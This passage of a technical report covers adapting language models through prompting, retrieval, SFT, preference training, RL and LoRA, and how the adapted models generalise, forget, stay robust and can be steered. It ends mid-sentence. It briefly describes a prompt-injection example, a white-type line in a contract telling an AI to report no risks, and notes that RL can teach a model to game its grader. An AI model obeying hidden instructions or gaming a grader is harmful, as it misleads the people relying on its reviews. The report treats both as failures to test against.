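# Customizing frontier language models reliably: generalisation, robustness and steerability in deployment

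## Ways to customize a language model and three ways it can fail

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies train these models for general use, so an organisation with a particular job in mind usually has to adapt one. Customization is any such adaptation, whether by training the model further, writing instructions for it, supplying it with documents, or altering its internal signals while it runs. The adapted model normally gets better at the job, but it is harder to see whether it gets worse at anything else, because the people who adapt a model mostly test it on that job.

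### How a general model comes about

Developers begin with pre-training. The model predicts each next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text, and training adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to improve the predictions. Most developers keep the details private, but the Allen Institute for AI published all of them for its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pre-training, followed by 100 billion tokens of "midtraining" on text chosen to strengthen code, mathematics and general knowledge. For the larger model, these early stages took about 47 days on a cluster of up to 1,024 chips, and everything after them took nine days.

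A model that has only been pre-trained continues text and does not really answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the pre-trained version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B supplied the right name, then went on to mention the governor of Florida and an executive order, along with stray web-page text. Tülu 3 405B, a version of the same model after further training, named George W. Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

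That further training is called post-training, and it generally combines supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. According to *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), supervised fine-tuning teaches form, preference training teaches taste as scored by a learned judge, and reinforcement learning with checkable rewards teaches judgment as checked by a program, such as a unit test.

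Companies can use the same methods again for their own purposes. In this report, the base model is the model before the customization under discussion, although many papers reserve the term for a model that has only been through pre-training. For most companies, the base model already follows instructions and declines harmful requests, so a careless customization can damage the behaviour learned in post-training as well as the knowledge from pre-training.

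### What a company can change

Suppose a company wants a model to review commercial contracts under English law. It has 2,000 old contracts, and its lawyers have listed the risks in each one. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) sorts the ways to customize a model by whether they change its input, its weights, or the signals passing through it as it runs (activation steering).

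The easiest way to customize a model is with a system prompt, a standing set of instructions that the model receives before each conversation. It needs no training data, though a few worked examples help. Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, cites an early test in which adding examples to the prompt raised GPT-3's accuracy on a trivia benchmark from 64.3% to 71.2%. OpenAI's *Model optimization* guide recommends prompting before any training and says it may be all a developer needs. But results can vary widely with the wording of the prompt and even the order of the examples.

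Retrieval also works on the input. Software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the question and pastes them into the prompt, so the company needs a searchable collection that somebody keeps up to date. In a small test Türkoğlu describes, a system searching a 2016 copy of Wikipedia correctly answered 70% of questions about the world leaders of 2016 and 4% of those about the leaders of 2018. Swapping the copy changed its answers without retraining. For the contract reviewer, the collection might hold the company's negotiating policy and recent court decisions.

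Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changes a model's weights by training it to reproduce ideal answers token by token. Each training example pairs a request with an ideal answer, here a contract with the lawyers' risk list. The dataset can be small. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide sets a minimum of 10 examples and reports improvements with 50 to 100, but cautions that the right number varies greatly.

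Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same request, one better and one worse. It suits cases where people can pick the better answer but can't write down the rule they used, such as a lawyer choosing which of two summaries to send to a client. In the older form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a separate reward model to predict people's choices and then train the language model to score well with it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs.

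Reinforcement learning (RL) with a grader needs only prompts and a way to score the model's answers, not ideal answers to copy. The model writes several answers to each prompt, the grader scores them, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI, which is now closing its fine-tuning service, illustrates this with questions about a fictional firm's security policy. The model must answer "yes", "no" or "needs review" and explain why. Half the score comes from an exact match on the verdict, and half from a second model that rates the explanation between 0 and 1. A grader for contract risks would be harder to build, since two good lawyers may well disagree on which risks to list.

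Continued pre-training trains the model further on next-word prediction, using a large body of text from one field. Olmo's midtraining stage is similar. The text doesn't need to contain questions and answers, but there has to be a lot of it. In law, that could mean statutes, judgments, textbooks and hundreds of thousands of contracts; two thousand contracts would be far too few. A company with enough text usually fine-tunes the model afterwards so that it can use what it has learned.

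Any method that trains the model can either adjust every weight, which is called full fine-tuning, or use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and learns a compact correction to them. For a layer whose weights form a grid of 4,096 by 4,096, about 16.8 million numbers, LoRA can write the correction as the product of two thin grids, 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, which together hold about 131,000 numbers, or 0.8% as many. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that LoRA typically matches the quality of full fine-tuning while updating less than 1% of the weights. That may not hold everywhere, since the paper that introduced QLoRA, a memory-saving variant, did not establish that it kept pace with full fine-tuning on the largest models in the study. A company can also detach the correction to get its base model back. While the correction is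 switched on, though, it can affect any answer, including answers that have nothing to do with contracts.

### Generalisation, robustness and steerability

Generalisation is the extent to which what a model learned in training carries over to cases unlike its training data. The company trains its model on the contracts, then gives it a lease for a shop in Germany. The training data contained no leases, and a different body of law decides which clauses bind the tenant. The model may have learned to identify who bears the loss under a clause, which would help with a lease anywhere, or it may have learned to put liability caps at the top of the list, which would not help much.

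A worse possibility is that the base model handled the German lease passably and the tuned model now treats it as an English supply contract. This is forgetting, a drop after customization in abilities the base model had. Retention is how much of those abilities remains. Measuring either requires running the base model on the same task, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a new skill failed to carry over or training damaged an old one. The model may also get worse at tasks unrelated to law, such as arithmetic or writing code.

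A robust model performs and behaves almost the same when an input is reworded, reformatted, noisy or hostile. For example, a bad scan of a familiar kind of contract might garble a few words and split the payment table across two pages, or the other side might hide a line in white type telling any AI system to report no risks. As long as the text is still legible, the correct list of risks is the same as for the clean copy. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han et al., 2026) treats robustness as part of reliability, which also includes accuracy when the inputs in use differ from those in training. For a customized model, it is useful to separate the two because they need different remedies. Examples of leases from other countries might fix the German problem but would not help with the bad scan.

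Then a manager uploads an ordinary English contract, cleanly typed, and asks for a neutral one-page summary, but the model returns a list of risks. This is a failure of steerability, which is how faithfully a model changes its behaviour when the prompt asks for something other than its default. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) point out in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* that a model's default and its steerability vary separately. A model can strongly favour risk lists by default and still write a neutral summary on request, which is presumably what the company wanted.

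Steering can also succeed only partly. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025) measures steerability as the distance between what the user wanted and what the model produced, and divides the error into miscalibration (too much or too little of the requested change) and side effects (changes nobody requested). The error is miscalibration if the manager gets two pages, and a side effect if she gets one page but it leaves out every figure in the contract.

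A steerable model changes its answer in response to the manager's request, and a robust model does not change it in response to the hidden white line, but both are instructions in the same prompt. A model that ignored everything except its trained task would resist the attack but be useless to the manager, while one that obeyed whatever it read last would follow the manager's request but could also follow the hidden line. This is one reason to test robustness and steerability together.

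### Why a good held-out score settles none of this

The usual check is for the company to hold back 200 of its 2,000 contracts, train the model on the other 1,800, and grade its risk lists for the 200 it has not seen. OpenAI gives its customers similar advice, recommending that they take the held-out set from the training dataset and make sure that both parts have roughly the same variety of inputs and answers. The check does catch overfitting, where a model memorises its examples and learns nothing it can reuse.

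But the 200 files include no leases and no German law. They are all clean, because the lawyers filed clean copies, and none contains an instruction hidden in white type. Every file comes with a request for a list of risks, so a model that could only produce risk lists might get full marks. A model that fails in all three ways would get the same score as one that doesn't.

The held-out score doesn't measure forgetting either. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared models that had reached similar scores on a new task through SFT and through RL, and found that the RL models kept much more of their earlier abilities. In RL, the grader that assigns rewards during training often scores the held-out answers too. OpenAI warns that a model may learn to earn high scores from a grader without being correct, and in that case the held-out score rises as the problem gets worse.

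### In-domain tests, out-of-domain tests and the usual benchmarks

The 200 contracts are an in-domain test because they are the kind of input the customization data covered. An out-of-domain test uses kinds of input that the data did not cover. The same benchmark can be in-domain for one model and out-of-domain for another, depending on their training data.

IFEval, the most common test of instruction following, has 541 prompts, according to *LIFT* (2026), each with one to three requirements that a short program can check, such as a length limit or a required word. The requirements come from only 25 templates. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) suspected that developers had trained their models on those templates, and built IFBench from 58 new ones. Models that scored above 80% on IFEval did far worse on IFBench, where GPT-4.1 and Claude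 3.7 Sonnet, leading models at the time, scored below 50%.

The team then ran RL on an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model, using the IFEval templates and 29 others that appear in neither test. The in-domain score, on IFEval, rose from 81.1 to 92.2. The out-of-domain score, on IFBench, rose from 25.5 to 44.6, so the skill carried over, but the model still failed more than half the time. The team also checked retention and found that mathematics and general knowledge scores fell by one to two points, while the score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of ordinary chat, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. Pyatkin and colleagues observed that models trained this way tend to put the constraint ahead of the task. Asked for a tiramisu recipe that never repeats a word, such a model may follow the rule but write a worse recipe.

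Much of the research on customization uses the same few benchmarks, mostly to measure retention.

| Benchmark | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice questions on school, university and professional subjects |
| TruthfulQA | Answer questions where a popular misconception suggests the wrong reply |
| HellaSwag | Pick the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene |
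| WinoGrande | Work out which of two things an ambiguous sentence refers to |
| GSM8K | Solve school-level mathematics word problems |
| HumanEval | Write short Python functions that pass automatic tests |
| IFEval | Obey requirements on form that a program can check |
| IFBench | The same, with requirements of newer and less familiar kinds |
| AlpacaEval 2 | Answer open-ended requests well enough for a judge model to prefer the reply |

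Most of these tests have long been too easy for the best models. An easy test can still show that something has broken, but it will miss damage to abilities harder than those it tests. IFEval comes closest to measuring steerability, but it covers only a small part of it because it is limited to instructions that a short program can check. Such a program can count the words in a summary but cannot tell whether the summary is neutral.

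Scores also change for reasons unrelated to ability. Lambert notes that changing a prompt's format can take a model's score from 60% to nearly zero, and that most of the Olmo team's post-training tests had a standard deviation of 0.25 to 1.5 points even when the set-up stayed the same. A drop of a point or two on MMLU is therefore weak evidence of forgetting. A large drop can also mislead. If the contract model now answers every question with a numbered list of risks, the marking program may not find the answer letter and may mark the response wrong, which makes a failure of steerability look like lost knowledge.

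The evidence includes theoretical predictions about the effects of training on narrow data, as well as controlled experiments, stress tests and studies of model internals, mostly on models small enough for researchers to retrain many times. Company case reports, surveys and suppliers' records cover commercial systems but usually give less detail about the testing.

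## What theory says about training on narrow data

Most theories of why RL preserves more of a model's earlier abilities than SFT does begin with the loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible. They treat the model as a policy, a rule that gives every possible answer a probability. In slightly simplified notation, Shenfeld and colleagues compare these two losses:

SFT loss = −E[ log π(y | x) ], where the answers y come from the training examples

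RL loss = −E[ A(x, y) × log π(y | x) ], where the model itself writes the answers y

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer, and π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives y in reply to x. E is the average over prompts and answers, and log is the natural logarithm. The SFT loss on an example answer is 2.30 when the model gives that answer a probability of 0.1, 0.69 at a probability of 0.5, and zero at 1, so SFT lowers the loss by making the example answers more likely. A(x, y) is the advantage, which compares the reward for y with the rewards for other answers to the same prompt. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

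RL can therefore learn from bad answers as well as good ones. It is also on-policy, meaning it trains on answers the model has just produced, whereas SFT uses answers from another source. Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments suggest that on-policy training is what reduces forgetting.

To say where each loss leads, the theory needs a measure of how far a policy has moved. The usual choice is KL divergence. For two policies P and Q, it is a sum over all possible answers:

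KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) × log( P(y) / Q(y) )

The divergence is zero if P and Q are identical and positive otherwise. The order of P and Q matters because the sum is weighted by P's probabilities. An answer with zero probability under P adds nothing to the sum, however likely it is under Q. But if an answer has positive probability under P and zero under Q, the divergence is infinite.

### The nearest correct policy

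Suppose the contract model has to say whether a clause caps the supplier's liability. There are two correct answers, a bare "yes" (A) and a "yes" with the clause number (B). The base model answers A with probability 0.4 and B with probability 0.1, and is wrong the rest of the time. After customization, a model that is always right could split its answers between A and B in any proportion. A grader that checks only correctness would give every split full marks, but some splits are much further from the base model than others.

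| Policy | A | B | Wrong | KL(new‖base) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Keeps A and B in proportion | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Always A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.92 |
| Always B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2.30 |

The proportional policy doubles the probability of each correct answer, so its divergence is log 2, or 0.69. No policy that is always right can have a lower divergence, because all of them must move 0.5 of probability away from the wrong answers. Always answering B increases the divergence by a further 1.61, because it also removes all probability from A.

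Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, policy-gradient training (the usual form of RL for language models) converges to the correct policy with the smallest KL(new‖base), which here is the 0.8 and 0.2 split. The proof treats training as two repeated steps. First, the model writes answers and the grader removes the wrong ones. This leaves the ratio of A to B unchanged, so the remaining answers form the nearest distribution with no wrong answers. Training then fits the model to this distribution as closely as the model's form allows.

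SFT has no such preference for nearby policies, and the policy it learns depends entirely on the labels. If the lawyers always wrote B in their examples, the loss is lowest when the model always says B, a policy with a divergence of 2.30. If the examples contained A and B in a ratio of four to one, SFT would lead to the same policy as RL.

The theorem assumes a finite set of answers, a reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, and a base model that already answers correctly some of the time. It also assumes that the set of policies the model can represent has a particular geometric form, which neural networks generally don't have, as Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge. Finally, each fitting step must be complete, or so nearly complete that the errors across all steps have a finite sum.

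Ordinary training takes one small step and then samples again, which changes the result even in this example. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a policy-gradient update in which the push on each answer is its current probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. At the start, the push is 0.2 for A and 0.05 for B. If small steps of this kind act directly on the scores behind the three probabilities, A's share of the correct answers grows from 80% to about 97% by the time the model is right 99% of the time. The divergence is then 0.76, compared with 0.64 for the nearest policy with the same accuracy. RL still ends up much closer to the base model than SFT on B would, but the model now rarely gives B.

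The theorem is about KL(new‖base), but the best predictor of forgetting in Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments was the opposite direction, KL(base‖new). On a toy image task, KL(base‖new) accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 93% for KL(new‖base).

KL(base‖new) is infinite for a policy that never makes the base model's mistakes, so it is only useful for policies that still make some. If the new policy is wrong 1% of the time, KL(base‖new) is 1.61 when A and B stay in their original proportion and 4.12 when the policy outputs B 98.9% of the time. Among policies with the same error rate, the proportional one minimises both KL(base‖new) and KL(new‖base). If a neural network can't represent that policy, the two divergences can be smallest for different policies.

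### How a small preference becomes a large one

Many RL runs include a penalty for moving away from the base model. Training then maximises the average reward minus KL(new‖base)/β, so a larger β means a weaker penalty. If the model could represent any policy at all, the best one would be the following, which Dierking and colleagues use in their analysis:

new(y | x) = base(y | x) × exp( β × r(x, y) ) / Z(x)

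Here r(x, y) is the reward, and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Lambert derives the same formula but uses β for the weight of the penalty, so a larger β means less change in that version.

If any correct answer to the liability question earns a reward of 1, setting β to 2 gives A a probability of 0.70, B 0.18 and wrong answers 0.12. A stays four times as likely as B, as in the base model. Raising β further moves the probabilities of A and B closer to 0.8 and 0.2.

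Rewards learned from people's preferences are rarely tied like this. Suppose the model initially writes two styles of contract summary equally often, and the reward for one is higher by 0.2. In a standard reward model, that gap means about 55% of raters prefer that style. With β at 1, the customized model would use it 55% of the time, matching the raters. With β at 10 the figure is 88%, and with β at 30 it is 99.8%. The odds in favour of the preferred style are multiplied by the exponential of β times the reward gap, which is 7.4 when β is 10 and about 400 when β is 30.

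Dierking and colleagues say that one source of such a gap is a slight majority (55%) among the people who rate answers. The other 45% were not wrong, and some of the company's clients presumably agree with them.

The formula applies to each prompt x separately. A request for the less popular style is a different x with its own rewards, so the formula alone does not imply that the model will stop following such requests. Experiments on steerability are needed to find out whether it stops.

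The result also depends on the base probability. If the base model gives an answer 1% of the time, the same reward advantage of 0.2 over everything else raises its probability to only 7% with β at 10, but to 80% with β at 30. An answer with zero probability stays at zero whatever its reward. Staying close to the base model is therefore a disadvantage when the base model is far from what the company needs. If the company wants a report format that the base model would never produce, RL has nothing to reinforce, whereas SFT can teach the format from examples.

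### Old and new behaviour as two modes

We can also view SFT and RL as fitting a model to a target, with KL divergence taken in opposite directions. Apart from a constant, the SFT loss is KL(examples‖model). RL with a penalty minimises KL(model‖target), where the target is the reweighted policy in the formula above.

In SFT, the loss is high wherever the examples contain answers to which the model assigns low probability, so the model has to cover everything in the data. In RL, the loss is averaged over the model's own answers, so the model can concentrate on one part of the target distribution with a fairly small increase in loss. This suggests that RL should cause more forgetting, because the model could drop an old behaviour altogether.

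In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) compared forgetting under RL and SFT in a simulation that used bell curves in place of language. The target had two peaks, or modes, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. They first used a single bell curve as the model and started it on the old mode. By the time its overlap with the new mode had risen by 0.9, on a scale from 0 to 1, its overlap with the old mode had fallen by 0.70 under RL and 0.64 under SFT, so RL forgot slightly more.

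Chen and colleagues then gave the model two bell curves, one already on the old mode and one free to move. This time, SFT reduced the overlap with the old mode by 0.12, while RL moved the free curve to the new task and left the other largely intact. They argue that this second set-up more closely resembles a language model, which has many behaviours before customization begins.

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proves theorems about the two-curve version. Let w be the share of the model's answers that come from the old mode. One theorem makes retention as easy as possible by assuming that both modes already have exactly the right shape, so training only has to set w. If SFT uses only new data, the loss is lowest when w is zero, because any probability that the model keeps for old behaviour is unavailable for the new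 examples. For modes that do not overlap, the loss is log(1/(1 − w)), which is 0.69 when half the answers are old, 0.11 when a tenth are, and zero when none are.

The downward pressure on w equals w minus the average probability the model assigns to a new example having come from the old mode. When the modes are far apart, that probability is almost zero, so w keeps falling. But the pressure weakens as w shrinks, and w never reaches zero in finite time. A company that stops training early may therefore lose much less of the old mode than it would at the theorem's end point.

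Replay, which mixes old data into the new, changes the end point for SFT. If 10% of the examples show the old behaviour, w settles at exactly that share, 0.1. Mixing the old behaviour into the model's output instead of the training data does not have this effect. The learned share still falls to zero, leaving only the fixed amount of old behaviour that the developer added.

RL benefits from replay for a different reason. If only 1% of the model's answers come from the old mode, about half of all batches of 64 answers will contain no old ones, and each of those batches trains the model as if the new task were the only one. With 10% replay, fewer than one batch in 1,000 has no old answers. Replay therefore makes RL more reliable, and reweighting the samples keeps the average update the same.

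In the main RL result, w settles at the correct value and the old mode survives. RL retains the old mode by construction, because the target in that theorem is a mixture that already includes it. The SFT data leave it out. Liang and colleagues point out that the comparison therefore depends on the targets as well as on the two objectives. SFT would also keep the old mode if its training data included it.

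On-policy training can also drive w to zero. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan analyse TTT-Discover, which trains a model on its own attempts at a single hard problem and gives extra weight to those with high rewards. In their analysis, w goes to zero if the new mode has the higher reward and there is no penalty for moving away from the starting model. If the modes overlap, a penalty that is too weak leads to the same result.

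The old mode can also survive but get worse, which Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan call drift. Under RL, the pressure on an old mode that is already correct has an upper bound containing the factor exp(−δ²/8), where δ is the distance between the modes in standard deviations. This factor is 0.61 when δ is 2 and 0.01 when δ is 6. The protection is weakest for old skills that closely resemble the new one. This is a problem for the contract company, because reading a German lease is probably closer to its training data than arithmetic is.

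### How training on some prompts changes answers to others

The two-mode model is a single distribution over answers, with no prompts, so risk lists can become more common only if other answers become rarer. A real model could in principle list risks when given a contract and still write a summary when someone asks for one. It forgets only if training on one kind of prompt also changes its answers to another kind.

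An influential account of how this can happen came from research on image recognition. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) divides a network into its features, the quantities it computes from an input, and its head, the final layer that turns those features into an answer. A new task often needs a new head, which may start with random weights. While the head is still wrong, training also changes the features, but mainly for inputs like those in the training data. The head then adapts to the changed features. Other kinds of input still produce something close to the old features, which the head no longer fits.

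Kumar and colleagues proved this for a simple two-layer network and then compared methods on ten image datasets. On average, fine-tuning the whole network gave 2% higher accuracy in-domain than training only the output layer (the head), but 7% lower accuracy out-of-domain. Training the head first and then the whole network beat ordinary fine-tuning in both settings. A company customizing a language model normally keeps the existing head, so it avoids the random head that causes the problem in the proof. Still, the same features serve many tasks, and the training data cover only a few of them.

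Liang and colleagues offer a newer account in which every training answer is correct and the damage comes from style. Their model treats each prompt as a list of numbers that calls for an answer with one of two meanings, such as "this clause is risky" or "this clause is acceptable". Each meaning can be phrased in several ways. The training answers always have the right meaning but use some phrasings more often than others.

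For the same model and prompt, SFT and RL shift the meaning of the model's answers in the same direction but affect phrasing differently. RL gives all correct phrasings the same reward, so phrasings that start out equally likely stay equally likely. SFT makes the phrasing favoured in its training data more likely, especially for prompts that resemble the average prompt in the new task.

Suppose the lawyers always write "material risk" for a risky clause but describe acceptable clauses in six different ways. SFT can teach the model to give "material risk" a high score based partly on the prompt's overall appearance as well as on the clause. On an older task with similar-looking prompts, the phrase may then outscore each of the six ways of saying "acceptable". Because the model outputs the highest-scoring phrase, it would then call an acceptable clause risky.

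The proof starts from a model that makes no mistakes on the old task and has no bias towards any phrasing. It also requires the new prompts to be off-centre on average, and the examples to favour one phrasing more strongly for one meaning than for the other. Under these conditions and with unlimited data, SFT produces errors on both tasks and RL produces none. But SFT's errors shrink towards zero if training continues for long enough in small steps.

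Liang and colleagues also simulated eight tasks in a row. When each step averaged over 10,000 fresh prompts, SFT caused forgetting at every learning rate they tried, while RL caused none. With only 25 prompts per task, RL also led to errors, but fewer than SFT. In the large-sample version, the difference between SFT and RL disappeared when the examples used all the phrasings equally often. If the same holds for real models, the contract company could reduce forgetting by varying the wording of its examples, which would be much cheaper than switching to RL.

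### Directions and sizes

None of this explains why a change measured on the new task should predict damage to other tasks, and Shenfeld and colleagues say they have no mechanism to offer. *TMS* (2026), which proposes a form of SFT closer to on-policy training, proves a limit that does apply to old tasks. If an old task is scored from 0 to 1, its average score cannot change by more than the average of √(2 × KL(new‖base)).

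To use this limit, the company would have to measure the divergence on prompts from the old tasks, but it probably doesn't have a list of everything its base model could do. The limit is also loose. At a divergence of 0.02, the score could still change by up to 20 percentage points, and at 0.5 it could change by any amount.

Many of the proofs also assume very small steps, unlimited data or training to convergence, whereas a developer has to choose a learning rate and when to stop. These choices may matter more than the differences the theory explains. In the experiments in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) on distillation, where one model learns from another's output, the learning rate affected forgetting more than whether the learner trained on its own answers.

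Theory is therefore most useful for predicting the direction of an effect, such as the effect of adding old data or weakening the penalty. It cannot predict whether training on 1,800 contracts will lower the model's mathematics score by half a point or by twenty.

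## Experiments on whether fine-tuning erases other abilities

Theory suggests that models usually forget less with RL than with SFT, but not how much less. To measure the difference, researchers train copies of the same base model with each method and test them on tasks unrelated to the training. Two groups did this in 2025 and concluded that models trained with SFT lose old skills as they learn new ones, while models trained with RL mostly keep them. In November 2026, a third group showed that much of the forgetting disappears when SFT uses smaller steps.

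### SFT against RL

Shenfeld and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an open 3-billion-parameter model. They trained separate copies on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use (choosing the right software function to call and filling in its inputs). SFT and RL used the same prompts. RL gave a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no penalty for moving away from the base model. For SFT on mathematics and chemistry, stronger models (DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o) wrote the example answers. They tested whether the copies retained other abilities using HellaSwag, TruthfulQA, MMLU, IFEval, WinoGrande and HumanEval.

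A poor choice of settings could spoil any single SFT or RL run, so the team trained dozens of models and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach between learning the new skill and keeping old abilities. With RL, scores on the old benchmarks barely changed as the new skill improved. With SFT they fell, most sharply in mathematics, where even small gains in the new skill came with substantial losses. In chemistry and tool use, most of the decline came as SFT approached its highest scores on the new skill. Repeating the SFT runs in chemistry with models of 7 and 14 billion parameters gave higher scores on both the new skill and the old benchmarks, but the same trade-off.

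To look for the cause, the researchers used a toy task small enough to run about 500 times per method. A small network first learned to label pictures of handwritten digits and of clothing, then trained further on the digits alone. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, and any odd label for an odd one, so each digit picture had five right answers. One SFT version labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. Another used 0 or 4 for even digits and 1 or 5 for odd ones. The researchers measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on the clothing pictures.

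In the toy image task, KL(base‖new), measured on the digits, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96), and the SFT and RL runs fell on the same curve. The size of the weight change accounted for only 34% to 58%, depending on the measure. In the language models, the KL curve accounted for 71%. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the weaker fit to noise in their estimates.

Their "oracle" test is stronger evidence than the correlation because it changes the labels while keeping the training method the same. For each picture, they drew training labels from the correct policy nearest to the base model, which keeps the base model's relative probabilities among the correct labels. SFT on these labels preserved more of the model's earlier abilities than RL did. At least in the toy task, then, the forgetting in SFT comes from the answers used for training, and choosing better answers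 can prevent it.

### Training on the model's own answers

A model's own answers may be a fair substitute for oracle answers, which nobody can calculate for a real language task. Chen and colleagues tested this on four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on instruction following, MMLU questions or Countdown, a puzzle where the goal is to write an equation that reaches a target number. They then tested it on the other two tasks, harder mathematics and two sets of safety prompts. For SFT, they used only correct answers generated by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

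On MMLU, SFT raised the score of Llama 3.1 8B by 11.1 points but lowered its average on the other tasks by 38.5. RL raised the score by 14.6 points without lowering that average. SFT produced the larger gain on instruction following, 25.2 points against 18.4 for RL, but it lowered the average on the other tasks by 27.8 points, against 3.4 for RL. After SFT on Countdown, the same model's win rate on the AlpacaEval chat test fell from 41.6% to zero, perhaps because it was answering every request as if it were an arithmetic puzzle.

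Chen and colleagues then removed features of RL one at a time. Dropping the penalty for moving away from the base model made little difference, except when Llama models were trained on instruction following. A simpler form of RL that doesn't compare answers with one another learned less but usually forgot roughly as little. Shenfeld and colleagues had similarly found that RL retained as much when it ignored wrong answers, whereas an off-policy method that used them forgot roughly as much as SFT. In both papers, RL forgot less than SFT because it used on-policy data.

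The answers also have to come from a fairly recent version of the model. When Chen and colleagues had the base model write all the answers before training began, SFT still caused severe forgetting. When the model wrote new answers at the start of each epoch (one pass through the training prompts), it forgot little or nothing, and it scored about as well as or better than ordinary SFT on the new task. This takes less compute than generating answers at every step, as RL does.

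The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights. At a tenth of the usual rate, the model forgot less but did not reach the same score on the new task, even after ten epochs instead of two.

### Self-distillation

Filtering a model's own answers still requires some way to tell which are correct. The contract company has the lawyers' risk lists, but no program that can grade a new one. Self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), which Shenfeld and other co-authors proposed in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), needs only the example answers. It uses two copies of the base model, a student and a teacher. With a contract, one step would go as follows:

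1. The student receives the contract and writes its own risk list.
2. The teacher receives the contract and the lawyers' list. For every position in the student's list, it calculates how likely each possible next token is.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities at those positions towards the teacher's.
4. The teacher's weights move slightly towards the student's, typically by 1% or 5% of the difference.

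In symbols, with x for the contract, c for the lawyers' list and y for the student's list:

SDFT loss = E[ Σ KL( teacher(· | x, c, y so far) ‖ student(· | x, y so far) ) ]

The sum runs over the tokens of y. The lawyers' list influences the student only through the teacher, so the student never has to copy the lawyers' wording. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan explain that the teacher changes slowly so that the student's training target doesn't shift rapidly.

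SDFT appeared to preserve older abilities very well. The base model averaged 65.5 on six older benchmarks, and after SDFT on new skills it still scored between 64.5 and 65.4. Ordinary SFT did much worse in the same paper. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) has since repeated this and other comparisons with different settings.

### Smaller steps

Joshi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the SDFT paper's tool-use data with ordinary SFT for two epochs. They changed only the learning rate and the batch size (the number of examples each update averages over).

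| Model | Tool use | Average of six older benchmarks | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 41.24 | 64.97 | 73.26 |
| SFT, rate 0.00005, batch 64 | 67.35 | 54.26 | 40.05 |
| SFT, rate 0.00001, batch 16 | 66.32 | 63.54 | 69.86 |
| SDFT, rate 0.00001, batch 64 | 67.35 | 64.39 | 69.11 |

With gentler settings, the SFT model scored 1.03 points lower on tool use than the first SFT model but retained 9.27 points more on the older abilities. The tool-use test has only 97 examples, so 1.03 points is one example. A developer who looked only at the tool-use score would have picked the first SFT model and lost almost half of the base model's IFEval score.

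They also reran four of Chen and colleagues' comparisons. Each cell in this table gives the gain on the new task and then the average change on the other tasks, in points.

| Model and new task | SFT, original settings | SFT, gentler settings | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, MMLU | +9.3 / −33.0 | +12.1 / +0.6 | +12.0 / −1.2 |
| Llama 8B, instruction following | +22.6 / −25.9 | +18.2 / −1.6 | +21.4 / −2.0 |
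| Llama 1B, MMLU | +4.3 / −24.0 | +6.2 / −2.7 | +8.7 / −0.1 |
| Llama 1B, instruction following | +26.3 / −20.8 | +24.6 / −3.9 | +21.6 / −0.3 |

The larger model no longer shows a difference in forgetting. The smaller model still retains more with RL, but the gap is 3 or 4 points instead of more than 20.

The "original settings" are partly a guess. Chen and colleagues' paper gives a learning rate of 0.000005 for its 8-billion-parameter models, but Joshi and colleagues used 0.00005, the rate in the training script that Chen's team released. That rate reproduced the severe forgetting, so it is probably the one used for the published SFT results.

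Batch size is a likely reason that a lower learning rate worked here but failed for Chen and colleagues. A lower rate makes each update smaller, so the model needs more updates. With 12,000 training questions, a batch of 128 gives about 94 updates per epoch, while a batch of 16 gives 750. Chen and colleagues normally used batches of 64 or 128.

The 2025 result from Shenfeld and colleagues is harder to attribute to poorly chosen training settings. They tried SFT learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.00009 and batch sizes from 16 to 128, and the models still lost other abilities. For chemistry, Joshi and colleagues chose settings within those ranges, a learning rate of 0.00003 and a batch size of 16, yet SFT gained 34.6 points on chemistry and lost only 1.4 on other abilities. The two studies used different models and example answers, which may contribute to the difference. Joshi and colleagues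 also had trouble reproducing the amount of SFT forgetting reported in the SDFT paper, and they don't know why.

### Choosing settings for gain and retention

If settings matter this much, a company needs a rule for choosing them. Joshi and colleagues propose picking the settings with the highest value of

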